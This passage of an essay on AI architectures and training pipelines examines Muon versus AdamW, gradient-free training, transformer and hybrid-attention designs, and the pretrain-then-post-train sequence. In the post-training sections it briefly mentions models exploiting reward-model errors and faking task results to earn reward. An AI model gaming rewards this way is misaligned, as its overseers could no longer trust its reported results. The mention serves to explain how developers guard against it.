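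Muon does not beat AdamW in every comparison. Khona and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA found that it consistently did so on models of up to 72 billion weights, especially when each step used a very large amount of text. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared the two on small models. Muon won all twenty comparisons in which both optimisers saw the same data, but AdamW did better on language for a given training time, because Muon spent more than half of that time on its own calculations. Good engineering at scale reduces this overhead. NVIDIA's figures for Kimi K2 imply that work on the model itself proceeded only about 2% more slowly with Muon. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) found that, in models with up to 600 million weights, which optimiser did better after fine-tuning depended on how much data the models had pretrained on.

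The switch also required new software. Adam handles each weight separately, so engineers can divide its work evenly among thousands of chips, but Muon needs a whole matrix at once. NVIDIA therefore built a system that assigns complete layers to chips. Developers accepted this extra work for a moderate gain, which suggests that Adam was never strongly locked in. Abandoning gradients would mean replacing more, but the same developers might make that change too if the gain were large enough. The switch to Muon doesn't show whether they would, because Muon starts from the same gradients as Adam. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes Muon as a form of gradient descent.

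### Neural networks trained without backpropagation

A better test of the method is whether developers can train a network without a backward pass. Evolution strategies are one way to do so. The training program copies a model many times, changes each copy's weights slightly at random, scores the copies on a task, and moves the original's weights towards the changes that scored well. Nothing has to be differentiable, and the program does not need to store the intermediate results that a backward pass uses.

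These methods already work on large pretrained models. In 2023, Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned models of up to 66 billion weights with a related method called MeZO, which tries a random change and its opposite and compares the errors. It performed about as well as ordinary fine-tuning on many of their tasks and used as little as a twelfth of the memory. In 2025, Qiu and colleagues applied evolution strategies to models of up to 8 billion weights. With only thirty altered copies per step, their method beat standard reinforcement learning methods on a puzzle of combining given numbers to reach a target.

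Pretraining without gradients is much harder, because each scored copy of the model provides a single number, while a backward pass provides a slope for every weight. Sarkar and colleagues pretrained a language model by evolution strategies in 2025, but only a small recurrent one. The disadvantage is less serious in reinforcement learning, where a long attempt at a task may produce only one score anyway. If gradient-free training becomes common, post-training seems the most likely place for it to start.

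Other researchers have tried to remove the backward pass by giving each layer its own training objective. Hinton's 2022 forward-forward algorithm trains each layer to respond strongly to real data and weakly to fake data. It came close to backpropagation on small image problems, though it was somewhat slower and often less accurate. In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of the next, and the network settles into a state with small prediction errors before the weights change. Innocenti and colleagues trained networks of up to 128 layers this way in 2025, but only on simple classification tasks.

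It is debatable whether any of these methods abandons gradient descent. Layers in the forward-forward algorithm and in predictive coding still follow the gradients of their own local errors. An evolution strategy's average change also approximates a gradient, though the program never calculates one. With a loose enough definition, supporters of this view could count almost any successful training method as gradient descent. The claim is easier to test if "gradient descent" means using gradients that a backward pass computes through the whole network. Under that definition there are real rivals, but none has matched backpropagation at pretraining a large language model. We therefore can't tell whether developers stay with backpropagation because switching is costly or because it is better.

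### Networks joined to search and symbolic programs

Gradient descent could also survive in a system that no longer has a neural network at its core. Cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long called for "neurosymbolic" AI, which combines networks with explicit rules and logic. In *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*, he dismisses LeCun's world model as "just another opaque, uninterpretable neural network". But even Marcus wants contributions from both traditions, so his proposal would supplement neural networks rather than replace them.

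Game-playing programs have worked this way for years. As LeCun and Manyika explain, one component identifies promising moves and another evaluates the resulting positions, so the program can search ahead without examining every possibility. Search makes these programs much stronger. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program DeepMind introduced in 2017, had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when its network chose moves alone. On that scale, a 200-point gap means the stronger player wins about three games in four.

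AlphaGeometry, which Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind and New York University published in 2024, allows something closer to the replacement test from the previous section. A symbolic program derives every consequence it can from a geometry problem. If it gets stuck, a neural language model suggests adding a point or line to the diagram, and the program tries again. The symbolic program solved 14 of 30 olympiad problems by itself, 18 with suggestions from rules that people had written, and 25 with suggestions from the language model. The network was clearly important, but Sinha and colleagues later solved 21 of the same problems without one by combining the symbolic program with an older algebraic technique, so the network's advantage over traditional methods was smaller than it first appeared.

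If people increasingly used AI to write conventional software that then did the work, neural networks could remain central to making AI products while becoming less central to the products themselves. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, is an example of program synthesis, in which a computer writes programs to meet a goal. Language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the system builds on the best ones. The finished program contains no neural network. Among other things, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best.

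In all three systems, a network trained by gradient descent supplies the suggestions, and search or checking decides which ones to use. The network is still a core component, but so is the search or checking. Geometry and Go have exact rules, which make checking easy, so results there are weaker evidence about open-ended tasks, such as giving advice, where nobody can write a complete test for a good answer.

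### Is the description too broad?

A serious objection is that "neural network" covers so many designs that the category is almost guaranteed to survive. Convolutional networks, transformers and LeCun's proposed world models all qualify. An industry could therefore replace nearly everything its engineers work on and still appear to have a fixed design.

It was once less clear that neural networks trained by gradient descent would dominate. Before 2012, many researchers preferred methods such as support vector machines, which separate examples with a boundary chosen to leave the widest margin, and others wrote rules by hand. Christiano guessed that someone in 1990 could easily have given a 10–20% chance to the kind of system that "prosaic AGI" describes. We learn something when a forecast with those odds comes true. We will learn much less from a correct forecast that leading models in 2030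 will be neural networks if an informed person today would already give it a 95% chance.

The description still rules some things out, such as boosted decision trees, which learn long series of yes-or-no questions and which many companies use to make predictions from tables of data. A system in the category must have learned from some measurable error or score, and its knowledge will lie mostly in numbers that nobody wrote by hand. These facts matter for safety research, but an engineer cannot work out from them how much memory the system will need or whether it can look back at the exact words of a long document.

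The objection therefore limits what the view can predict but doesn't show that the view is false. Supporters should say in advance what would count against the view, so that it remains falsifiable. There would be clear evidence against it if several leading developers pretrained their main models without a backward pass, at similar or lower cost, and such models made up most new releases for some years. The view would also fail if systems with no trained network matched language models on open-ended work, or if developers of combined systems could replace the network with hand-written rules and lose little. A new optimiser, a successful JEPA or evolution strategies confined to fine-tuning would not refute it.

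## The case for the transformer

Predicting that later AI systems will be transformers is riskier than predicting that they will be neural networks, but it gives an engineer more information. A standard transformer, for example, can access the exact words of a long document, and its memory use grows with the document's length. The case for calling the transformer the dominant design rests mainly on its record. It spread from one task to most of the field, and years of attempts to replace it had failed by the end of 2024. Since then, several developers have replaced many of its attention layers with recurrent ones, so whether the transformer is the dominant design increasingly depends on what counts as a transformer.

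### From translation to other kinds of data

The Google researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 tested it mainly on translation. It scored 28.4 on a standard English-to-German test, more than 2 points above the previous best. It also trained quickly because it could process all the words in a sentence at once during training, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. The recurrent networks of that period had to process a sentence one word at a time. Sasha Rush, a computer scientist who was then developing translation software, recalled in a 2022 episode of the CS224U podcast that he immediately saw the transformer's value for translation, but not how important it would become elsewhere.

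Researchers soon found that nearly the same network could handle other data if they cut it into pieces and treated each piece as a token. *The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026) gives two examples. The Vision Transformer cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 square patches and processes them as a sequence. The Audio Spectrogram Transformer does the same with a spectrogram, a picture of which pitches a recording contains at each moment. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind used in 2020 to predict the shapes of proteins, also relies heavily on attention.

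The transformer's main weakness is the amount of computation it needs for long inputs. An attention layer compares about 500,000 pairs of positions in a text of 1,000 tokens and about 500 billion in a text of 1 million tokens, so a thousand times as much text needs a million times as many comparisons. The writer Gwern keeps a bibliography of proposed remedies, such as adding a recurrent memory or an explicit summary of earlier text.

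None of these had displaced attention by the end of 2024. A question on the play-money forecasting site Manifold, *Will a new deep learning paradigm replace the transformer*, would have resolved to "yes" only if practitioners commonly recognised a successor with no attention layers as better and several leading models used it. It resolved to "no". While preparing a talk in 2022 on what had changed about transformers in five years, Rush had similarly found that the important innovations had been in data and training, and that code from 2017 still looked much like current code. Murmann and Frenken's theory predicts this pattern, in which work moves to other parts of a product once its core is stable.

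### Whether the transformer works on a new principle

Murmann and Frenken sort products into classes by operational principle, so it matters whether the transformer works differently from earlier networks or is only a larger one. Giunti and Garavaglia (2026), in *The Transformer Paradigm*, argue that it works differently. In an ordinary layer, training fixes all the weights, and the text only supplies the numbers that the layer multiplies by them. In an attention layer, the text also determines some of the weights:

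1. Weights fixed by training turn the numbers at each position into three new lists, the query, the key and the value.
2. The layer multiplies the current position's query by the keys of other positions to get relevance scores. The keys act as the weights of a small network.
3. It converts the scores into shares and uses them to average the values, which act as the weights of another small network.

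Suppose the query at "it" is (1, 0), the key at "kettle" is (2, 0) and the key at "stove" is (0, 1). The scores are 2 and 0, which become shares of about 88% and 12% if we leave out a scaling step. A different sentence would produce different keys, so the same query would give different shares without any further training.

Giunti and Garavaglia accept that some earlier networks also generated weights as they ran. They consider the transformer new because it combines building weights from its input, doing so at many positions in parallel, and letting the positions influence one another. They illustrate the effect with a Turing test, in which people talk to a human and a machine and try to tell which is which. When a 187-word prompt gave GPT-4.5 a personality and a writing style, judges took it for the human in 72.8% of 254 conversations. With a 21-word prompt, they did so in 35.5% of 141.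 The model was clearly sensitive to its prompt, but without a comparison to a network that lacks this kind of processing, the result is weak evidence about the cause.

If the argument is right, a transformer differs from an older network more as an aeroplane differs from a balloon than as a V-8 differs from a six-cylinder engine. But the new class would include more than transformers. Linear attention, a kind of recurrent layer, multiplies a key by a value at each position and adds the result to a running table of numbers. It later multiplies queries by that table. This table, too, is a set of weights that the text has determined. Giunti and Garavaglia say that other architectures could use the same principle. Their argument therefore supports a dominant operational principle, but it puts some of the transformer's main rivals in the same class.

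### Merit or monoculture

Seol agrees that the transformer dominates but thinks this "structural monoculture" is a mistake. In the brain, areas with different functions have different structures. The primary visual cortex has a dense fourth layer of cells, for example, while an area that detects motion has thick fifth and sixth layers. AI developers, by contrast, use one structure for text, images and sound. Seol argues that the transformer was the easiest choice rather than the best one, because graphics chips are very good at the large matrix multiplications it uses. Seol instead proposes a system of different modules that communicate through standard interfaces, including a convolutional module for vision and a transformer for memory of events.

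The comparison with the brain is not strong evidence that AI needs such variety, because engineers don't face the same constraints as evolution. The hardware explanation is better but incomplete. It helps explain why recurrent networks lost ground, since they left parallel chips partly idle. But convolutional networks also run well on graphics chips, and transformers still overtook them on many image tasks. Seol points out that convolutional networks need less data to recognise images. That advantage matters less to a developer with billions of images.

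Rush described in 2022 how an early lead could turn into lock-in. Companies have to plan very large models years ahead, so they avoid major changes. Chipmakers then design for the transformer because it works, which makes alternatives harder to try. To see whether this has happened, we need cases in which a developer had to choose between the transformer and a serious alternative.

### MiniMax's return to full attention

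The Chinese company MiniMax switched from a hybrid design to full attention in 2025. Its earlier model, MiniMax-Text-01, combined linear attention with full attention, in which every position can draw on all earlier ones. Its M2 model, released that October, used full attention in all 62 layers. Haohai Sun, the company's head of pretraining, explained the decision in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*

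Quality was the main reason. The hybrid had seemed as good as full attention on the standard tests of the time, but at a larger scale it was clearly worse at reasoning that combines several facts. MiniMax then designed new tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it passed them. Sun still did not trust the result, because nobody knew whether those tests would predict performance in larger models or what other weaknesses the hybrid might have.

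The company's technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), gives figures for a different alternative, in which some layers see only a sliding window of recent text:

| Test during pretraining | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Extracting common words, 32,000 tokens | 99 | 99 |
| Extracting common words, 128,000 tokens | 90 | 72 |
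| Translation using material in the prompt | 60 | 45 |

A developer who looked only at the first three rows would have seen no reason to keep full attention. But the experiment was limited because MiniMax made these hybrids by converting a model partway through pretraining instead of training them from scratch. Sun noted that a model learns early which attention units should search the whole text, and that later training can hardly change this. The figures therefore show that converting an existing model is difficult, but they are weaker evidence of what a new hybrid could do.

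Sun's other reasons concerned software. Unlike full attention, linear attention lacked mature tools for prefix caching, which saves the work done on text that many requests share, and for speculative decoding, in which a fast method drafts several tokens and the main model checks them. It was also more sensitive to rounding. Sun thought all these problems looked solvable. The AI writer Sebastian Raschka agrees in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, describing them as constraints of current implementations rather than limits of the method. These problems are switching costs, so they are some evidence of lock-in. But MiniMax also believed that full attention gave better answers, and a developer who stays with the better product need not be locked in.

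### The success of hybrids

Other developers solved enough of these problems to build very strong hybrids. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), K3 performed better overall than every model in the company's comparison except Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol. Most of K3's layers use linear attention. Moonshot AI also wrote software for prefix caching with these layers and contributed it to vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models. This removed one of Sun's obstacles for other developers too.

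NVIDIA's hybrids use Mamba-2, another kind of recurrent layer. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that a model with 550 billion weights matched the accuracy of other leading open models while producing text five times as fast. The company kept the combination in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), released in October. These comparisons show that a developer can give up most full-attention layers and still compete near the top, but they do not show that hybrids are better in general, because the developers ran them themselves and the models differ in much more than their layers.

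Some developers have given up full attention entirely, though they still apply the standard attention calculation to some positions. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI's November update, replaced K3's remaining full-attention layers with ones that read at most 2,048 selected positions. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) describes other recent models that mix linear attention with sliding-window layers. NVIDIA has been more cautious, keeping a few attention layers in its Nemotron 3 family to pass information accurately between any two positions (*NVIDIA Nemotron 3*, 2025).

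MiniMax has since changed course again, though not back to linear attention. When it announced its M3 model, MiniMax called full attention's rapidly growing compute requirements an "inherent flaw". M3 uses sparse attention, which Lai, Xu and colleagues describe in *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026). A small added component scores blocks of 128 tokens and selects 16 of them, and the attention layer reads only those 2,048 tokens. In a test model with 109 billion weights, this matched ordinary attention on benchmarks and cut the attention computation per token by a factor of 28.4 for texts of a million tokens. Lai and colleagues say they stayed with this family of methods to reuse as much existing software and hardware as possible. This is better evidence of lock-in than M2 was, because the cost of switching shaped the choice of a replacement. That cost kept the basic attention calculation in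 place, while the rule for which positions to read changed.

### How much attention makes a transformer

Forecasting questions are a useful source of definitions because someone eventually has to apply them. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* classes a model as a transformer if attention layers move most of the information between positions, and it counts linear attention as attention. Manifold's *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?* is stricter and treats a "significant fusion of a transformer with other components" as a different architecture. The question about replacement by 2024 was looser than either, because a model with even one attention layer would not have counted as a successor.

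Kimi K3 has 69 linear-attention layers and 24 full-attention layers, according to Raschka. If linear attention counts as attention, all 93 layers are attention layers, so K3 is plainly a transformer and could not have counted as the transformer's successor. If it does not, attention layers make up only 26% of the total, so K3 fails any test that requires a majority and probably belongs to a new architecture.

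Mamba-2 is even harder to classify. Its name does not include the word "attention", but its inventors showed in 2024 that its calculation is closely related to linear attention. Someone who counts Kimi's recurrent layers as attention therefore needs a good reason to exclude NVIDIA's Mamba-2 layers.

The best definition of a transformer depends on what we want to predict. For estimating memory use, K3 is a different design from a standard transformer, because most of its layers store a fixed-size summary. For predicting whether a model can quote an earlier passage exactly, K3 is better grouped with transformers, because 24 of its layers can still access that passage directly. The transformer has a strong claim to be the dominant design if leading models need only keep some attention to count as transformers, but a much weaker one if they need attention in every block.

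### Rivals that change what the model predicts

Some researchers want to change more than the attention layer. Diffusion language models abandon left-to-right writing. A common version starts with a row of blanks, guesses all the missing tokens at once, keeps the most probable guesses and repeats the process for the rest. This lets it produce many tokens per step. In 2025, Nie and colleagues trained LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion weights, and found it competitive with Meta's Llama 3 model of the same size. Google DeepMind's experimental Gemini Diffusion, from the same year, wrote about 1,479 tokens a second. It roughly matched the small Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite on several coding tests but scored 40.4% on a test of graduate-level science, compared with Flash-Lite's 56.5%. By December 2025, Ant Group and its collaborators had converted a left-to-right model into a diffusion model with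 100 billion weights.

The joint-embedding models that LeCun favours predict a summary of missing data instead of the data itself. Meta trained one such model, V-JEPA 2, in 2025 on more than a million hours of video. It scored 77.3% on a test of recognising hand movements. After further training on less than 62 hours of robot video, it could plan simple tasks for robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data. This is notable for robotics, but it does not show that such a model could replace a language model at writing or programming.

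LLaDA and V-JEPA 2 both use transformers. LLaDA removes the usual restriction that keeps each position from attending to later ones, and V-JEPA 2 applies attention to pieces of video. If either approach became dominant, it would displace next-token prediction but might leave the transformer in place. The stricter Manifold question would still count a diffusion language model as a new architecture. That criterion conflates the kind of network with its training task, which developers can change separately.

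### What the closed laboratories disclose

Most of this evidence comes from models whose developers publish their designs. In its 2023 report, OpenAI called GPT-4 a "Transformer-style" model but withheld further details of its architecture, including its size. In its 2025 report, Google described the Gemini 2.5 models as mixture-of-experts transformers, which send each token to only a few experts, but did not say how their attention layers are arranged. Anthropic has not published the architecture of its recent Claude models.

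The layer designs of Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol, the two models that Moonshot AI ranked above K3, are undisclosed. Either model could be a standard transformer, a hybrid or something else. In 2025 OpenAI published the design of its gpt-oss models, which alternate full attention with sliding windows, but a company may build its open and closed models differently. No leading closed model is publicly known to have abandoned attention, but this doesn't establish that they all use it.

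### The Rush–Frankle wager

Rush has a bet on this question with Jonathan Frankle, another AI researcher. The proposition, reproduced in Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, is that a "Transformer-like" model will still have the best results on most language-processing benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Frankle bet for it and Rush against it. Rush hoped that a small laboratory would find something new, and was impressed by S4, an early state-space model. By October 2022, Rush expected to lose.

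The proposition does not define "Transformer-like". A Manifold user asked Rush about mixture-of-experts models and reported that they count as long as the experts are transformers. Another user asked about Jamba, an early hybrid, but got no ruling. In 2022, Rush was unsure whether a diffusion model made mostly of transformer blocks would count.

Traders on Manifold gave Frankle's side a 64% chance on 19 April 2026, up from 56% in August 2025. A similar question on the forecasting site Metaculus (2024) has the same deadline but is about "transformer models", and forecasters there put the chance at 98% on 22 November 2025. Frankle's side should be at least as likely as the Metaculus statement, because the wager's wording is looser and every transformer is presumably Transformer-like. Only 19 people had forecast on Metaculus and Manifold uses play money, so neither figure deserves much weight.

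With less than a month to go, Frankle looks likely to win. Rush would need the best models not to be transformers, and the strongest publicly documented alternatives are hybrids that still contain attention. If the leading closed models turned out to be hybrids too, the two researchers would have to decide whether "Transformer-like" includes them.

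## The case for the pretrain-then-post-train pipeline

Rush and Frankle might not agree on whether Kimi K3 is "Transformer-like", but they could easily agree that Moonshot AI pretrained it and then post-trained it, as developers of standard transformers do. The industry may therefore have settled on this production process, regardless of the network's architecture.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most of the methods AI developers use only harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. If he is right, developers could replace all of those methods and still begin by training a predictor, which is a reason to expect the pipeline's first step to last.

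### A sequence that suits many networks

The pipeline worked for language before transformers became the standard architecture. In January 2018, Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder published ULMFiT, a method that pretrained a recurrent network to predict the next word of Wikipedia articles and then fine-tuned it to sort texts into categories. With 100 labelled examples, it matched a network trained from scratch on 100 times as many. Later that year, OpenAI used the same two steps to train its first GPT model, a transformer.

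Pretraining first makes sense because ordinary text is plentiful, while labelled examples and graded tasks are scarce, and a model that has already learned from the text gets more out of each example. This reasoning does not depend on attention. Moonshot AI kept the same order in three successive models: K2, which handled only text; *Kimi K2.5* (2026), which added images to both stages; and K3, which replaced most of the full-attention layers. Even V-JEPA 2 learned from general video before robot video.

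The pipeline may also influence which networks developers choose. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a hybrid model whose developers compared two kinds of recurrent layer in models of 5 to 15 billion weights. The better layer lowered the loss, the model's error at predicting text, by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 percentage points. A layer that learned badly from prediction but very well from some other kind of training would lose such a comparison. Over time, developers may fill their models with parts that suit the pipeline, which would make it harder to replace.

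### From human ratings to long tasks

Post-training has changed much more than the overall sequence. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, takes OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 as the first standard recipe. It had three steps:

1. People wrote good answers, and the model learned to imitate them.
2. People compared pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict which one they would prefer.
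3. Reinforcement learning adjusted the first model so that its answers earned higher scores from the reward model.

The second step uses the gap between two answers' scores, A's minus B's, to predict which one people will prefer. The predicted probability that they prefer A is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−gap), so a one-point lead means about 73%. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model trained this way, with 1.3 billion weights, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

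A reward model only estimates what people like, and the model being trained can learn to exploit errors in that estimate. In mathematics and programming, developers can check the answer instead. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, made reinforcement learning on checkable answers the centre of post-training. The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and each attempt scores 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in four is right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the steps in the right attempt more likely.

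DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without first training it on examples of good answers. The resulting model, R1-Zero, scored 71.0% on a difficult American mathematics competition, up from 15.6% at the start of this training, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1 itself, DeepSeek alternated between training on examples and reinforcement learning.

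Developers have since added a stage between pretraining and post-training, called mid-training, which continues next-token prediction on selected data such as large amounts of machine-written reasoning. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, discussed it on a podcast in September 2026 (*AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel, 2026). According to 张, in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Millidge thinks mid-training takes a model 80% of the way to where it ends up after reinforcement learning. If so, some of the progress that people credit to reinforcement learning comes from next-token prediction.

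Reinforcement learning tasks have also become much longer. Lambert reproduces figures from Microsoft AI in which the median attempt at a mathematics or science problem took 7 minutes and one turn. The median software engineering task took 93 minutes and 249 turns, as the model ran commands and read the results.

### How Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3

Kimi K3, a July 2026 model trained in these two stages, has 2.78 trillion weights. Its predecessor had about 1 trillion and was pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025).

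During pretraining, Moonshot AI lengthened the texts in four steps, from 8,000 tokens to 1 million. The part of the model that processes images also learned from scratch by next-token prediction. Moonshot AI found that starting with an image network already trained to match pictures with captions, as developers often do, made training less stable without improving the results. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, which draws on the company's technical report, says that overall K3 needs 40% of the computation K2 needed to reach the same error on unseen data, based on curves fitted to training runs.

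In post-training, Moonshot AI first trained the model on examples, then used reinforcement learning to train nine versions of it, one for each combination of three kinds of task (general, coding and agent tasks) and three levels of effort. It controlled effort by limiting the number of tokens and giving any attempt that went over the limit a reward of −1. Lowering the limit produced the versions that write less before answering.

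Agent tasks also need a place to run the model's commands. Across training and evaluation, Moonshot AI created 51,219,741 sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, from about 1.5 million starting configurations. A sandbox can spend 98% of its time waiting for the model to produce text, so the company wrote software that saves and pauses it in 133 milliseconds and resumes it in 49. The company also had to guard against cheating. The model received no reward for a web development task if it faked the result or if the project failed to build.

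Finally, Moonshot AI combined the nine versions, called teachers, into one model. The final model writes its own answer, and the teacher for that kind of task and effort level scores each token. The reward is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the final model's, kept within set limits. If the final model gave a token a 20% probability, the reward is about 0.69 if the teacher would have given it 40%, and about −0.69 if the teacher would have given it 10%. The final model gets feedback on every token this way, whereas checking an answer gives one score for the whole attempt. Lambert traces this technique to a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi and reports that DeepSeek-V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra use it too.

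### How developers divide their computing power

The first stage once used nearly all the computing power for training, but that has changed. Lambert reproduces estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis for Anthropic and OpenAI combined:

| Share of all computing | Early 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 67% | 7% |
| Post-training and reinforcement learning | 5% | 55% |

The rest goes to other work, such as serving customers. If we leave that out, pretraining's share of training fell from 93% to 11%.

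These company-wide shares do not show how computing is divided in making a single model, partly because one pretrained model can support several products. SemiAnalysis reports, for example, that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. Suppose a company uses 100 units of computing to pretrain a model, then makes five products from it using 60 units each. Post-training accounts for 75% of the company's training total, even though each product has had 100 units of pretraining and only 60 of post-training. Company totals also include experiments. At the three companies covered in Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, experiments use more computing than final training runs.

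Reinforcement learning also uses chips less efficiently, because the model writes out its attempts one token at a time. Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning runs at 5–20% of a chip's maximum speed, compared with 15–35% for pretraining. At the midpoints of those ranges, reinforcement learning needs twice as much chip time for the same number of calculations. If SemiAnalysis's shares measure chip time, the ratio of 55% to 7%, about eight to one, would be about four to one in calculations.

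Even so, at least one product took more computing for reinforcement learning than for pretraining the model underneath it. Cursor, which makes programming software, disclosed this about its Composer 1.5 model, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026).

The pipeline may itself work best with a larger share of reinforcement learning as training budgets grow, so a fixed cutoff such as 50% may not show when "pretrain, then post-train" stops being a fair description. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested this with chess, which needs little enough compute for many complete training runs. Their models learned to predict moves in human games, studied examples of reasoning, and then practised puzzles through reinforcement learning, with a reward only if every move was right. For a model with 20 million weights,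 the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% at small budgets, where extra practice could not make up for weak earlier training, to 32% at large ones.

The pretrain-then-post-train description would therefore still fit if reinforcement learning took 95% of the computing, as long as the other 5% determined how well it worked. A better test than the share of computing is whether more pretraining still improves the final model. It did in the chess experiments and in a 1-billion-weight language model that Shen and colleagues trained on mathematics. With longer pretraining, that model improved faster during reinforcement learning and scored higher after a given amount of it. The description would stop fitting if pretraining no longer made such a difference, or if developers mixed the two kinds of training so thoroughly that neither came first.

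### Sutskever and the end of pretraining

In a December 2024 talk, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever predicted that pretraining as we know it would end. Computing power keeps growing, but there is only one internet, and he compared its data to a fossil fuel. Developers would have to turn to agents, machine-written data and more computation when a model answers.

The following year seemed to support this. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, developers had scaled up pretraining a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4. OpenAI scaled it up another tenfold for GPT-4.5, but soon withdrew the model. But developers may have been choosing what was then the cheaper way to improve. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI's former research chief, Bob McGrew, argues that pretraining "isn't dead" but is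 on hold until the easy gains from reasoning run out.

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of thirteen models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the probability that a model typically gives to the correct next token went from growing 2% a year to growing 17%. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data as confirmation that pretraining has not stalled. Moonshot AI has also reinvested in pretraining. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, the company argues that open models would all end up alike if developers kept applying better post-training to pretrained models of similar size.

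OpenAI measured these losses on its own code, so they may not reflect progress on other kinds of text. Sutskever could also still be partly right, because if the recent gains came from machine-written data, developers have replaced pretraining as people knew it in 2024 with a different method under the same name. In either case, developers would still pretrain a model and then post-train it.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to OpenAI's data with evidence that the second stage matters in its own right. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. Kaplan compared several OpenAI models on Anthropic's capability index, which combines many tests. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures:

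| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Better pretraining raised GPT-4.5's score ten points above GPT-4o's, while reinforcement learning raised o3's score 22 points above GPT-4o's with almost no change in loss. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cautions that the test settings differed between models, but the gap is large. It counts against a strong reading of Pachocki's argument, in which post-training adds little of its own.

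### Learning from experience instead of people

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, went further in their 2025 essay on the "era of experience". They argue that a system that learns from human data cannot go far beyond what people already know, and that the best of this data will soon run out. They say future agents should learn mainly from long streams of their own actions and the results. The rewards should come from the world, such as a user's heart rate for a fitness agent, instead of from people's opinions of an answer. Silver had already worked on one example, AlphaZero, which learned Go and chess without human games.

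One of their examples, AlphaProof, also fits the pipeline. This Google DeepMind system for proving theorems started from a pretrained language model and about a hundred thousand human-written proofs, then generated a hundred million proofs through reinforcement learning.

A model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, because their scores are equal. A model that solves a problem once in a million tries would succeed in only about one of every 16,000 groups of 64 attempts, and a network with random weights would succeed far less often at writing a working program. Shen and colleagues conclude that learning from experience alone is not yet practical for language models. AlphaZero avoided this problem because a game of Go always ends with a winner, even when the moves are random.

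Their experiments do support Silver and Sutton on another point. On hard chess puzzles, reinforcement learning brought out correct moves that the model had almost never chosen before. If the same holds for language, models sometimes discover things during post-training instead of only shaping what they learned in pretraining. But when the model had sixteen tries at each puzzle, more pretraining often helped more than further reinforcement learning.

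Other researchers have moved rewards into pretraining. In 2025, Hatamizadeh and colleagues at NVIDIA rewarded a model whenever a short passage of reasoning raised the probability it gave to the text that came next in the document. The method needs no answer key, so it works on ordinary documents. It raised the average score of a 12-billion-weight hybrid model on mathematics and science tests from 43% to 61%, but that model had already completed most of its normal pretraining.

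In robotics, *ADEPT* (2026) used reinforcement learning in both stages of training a robot controller. The controller practised the broad skill of moving objects into target positions, then adapted to narrower manipulation tasks. *ADEPT* cut the learning rate a hundredfold for the second stage to keep the new behaviour close to the old. This approach keeps the pipeline's order of broad training followed by narrow training, but the first stage no longer involves learning to predict data. That counts for the pipeline if "pretraining" means any broad first stage, but against it if the term covers only prediction. The looser meaning would make the case for the pipeline much harder to refute.

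### Models that keep learning after release

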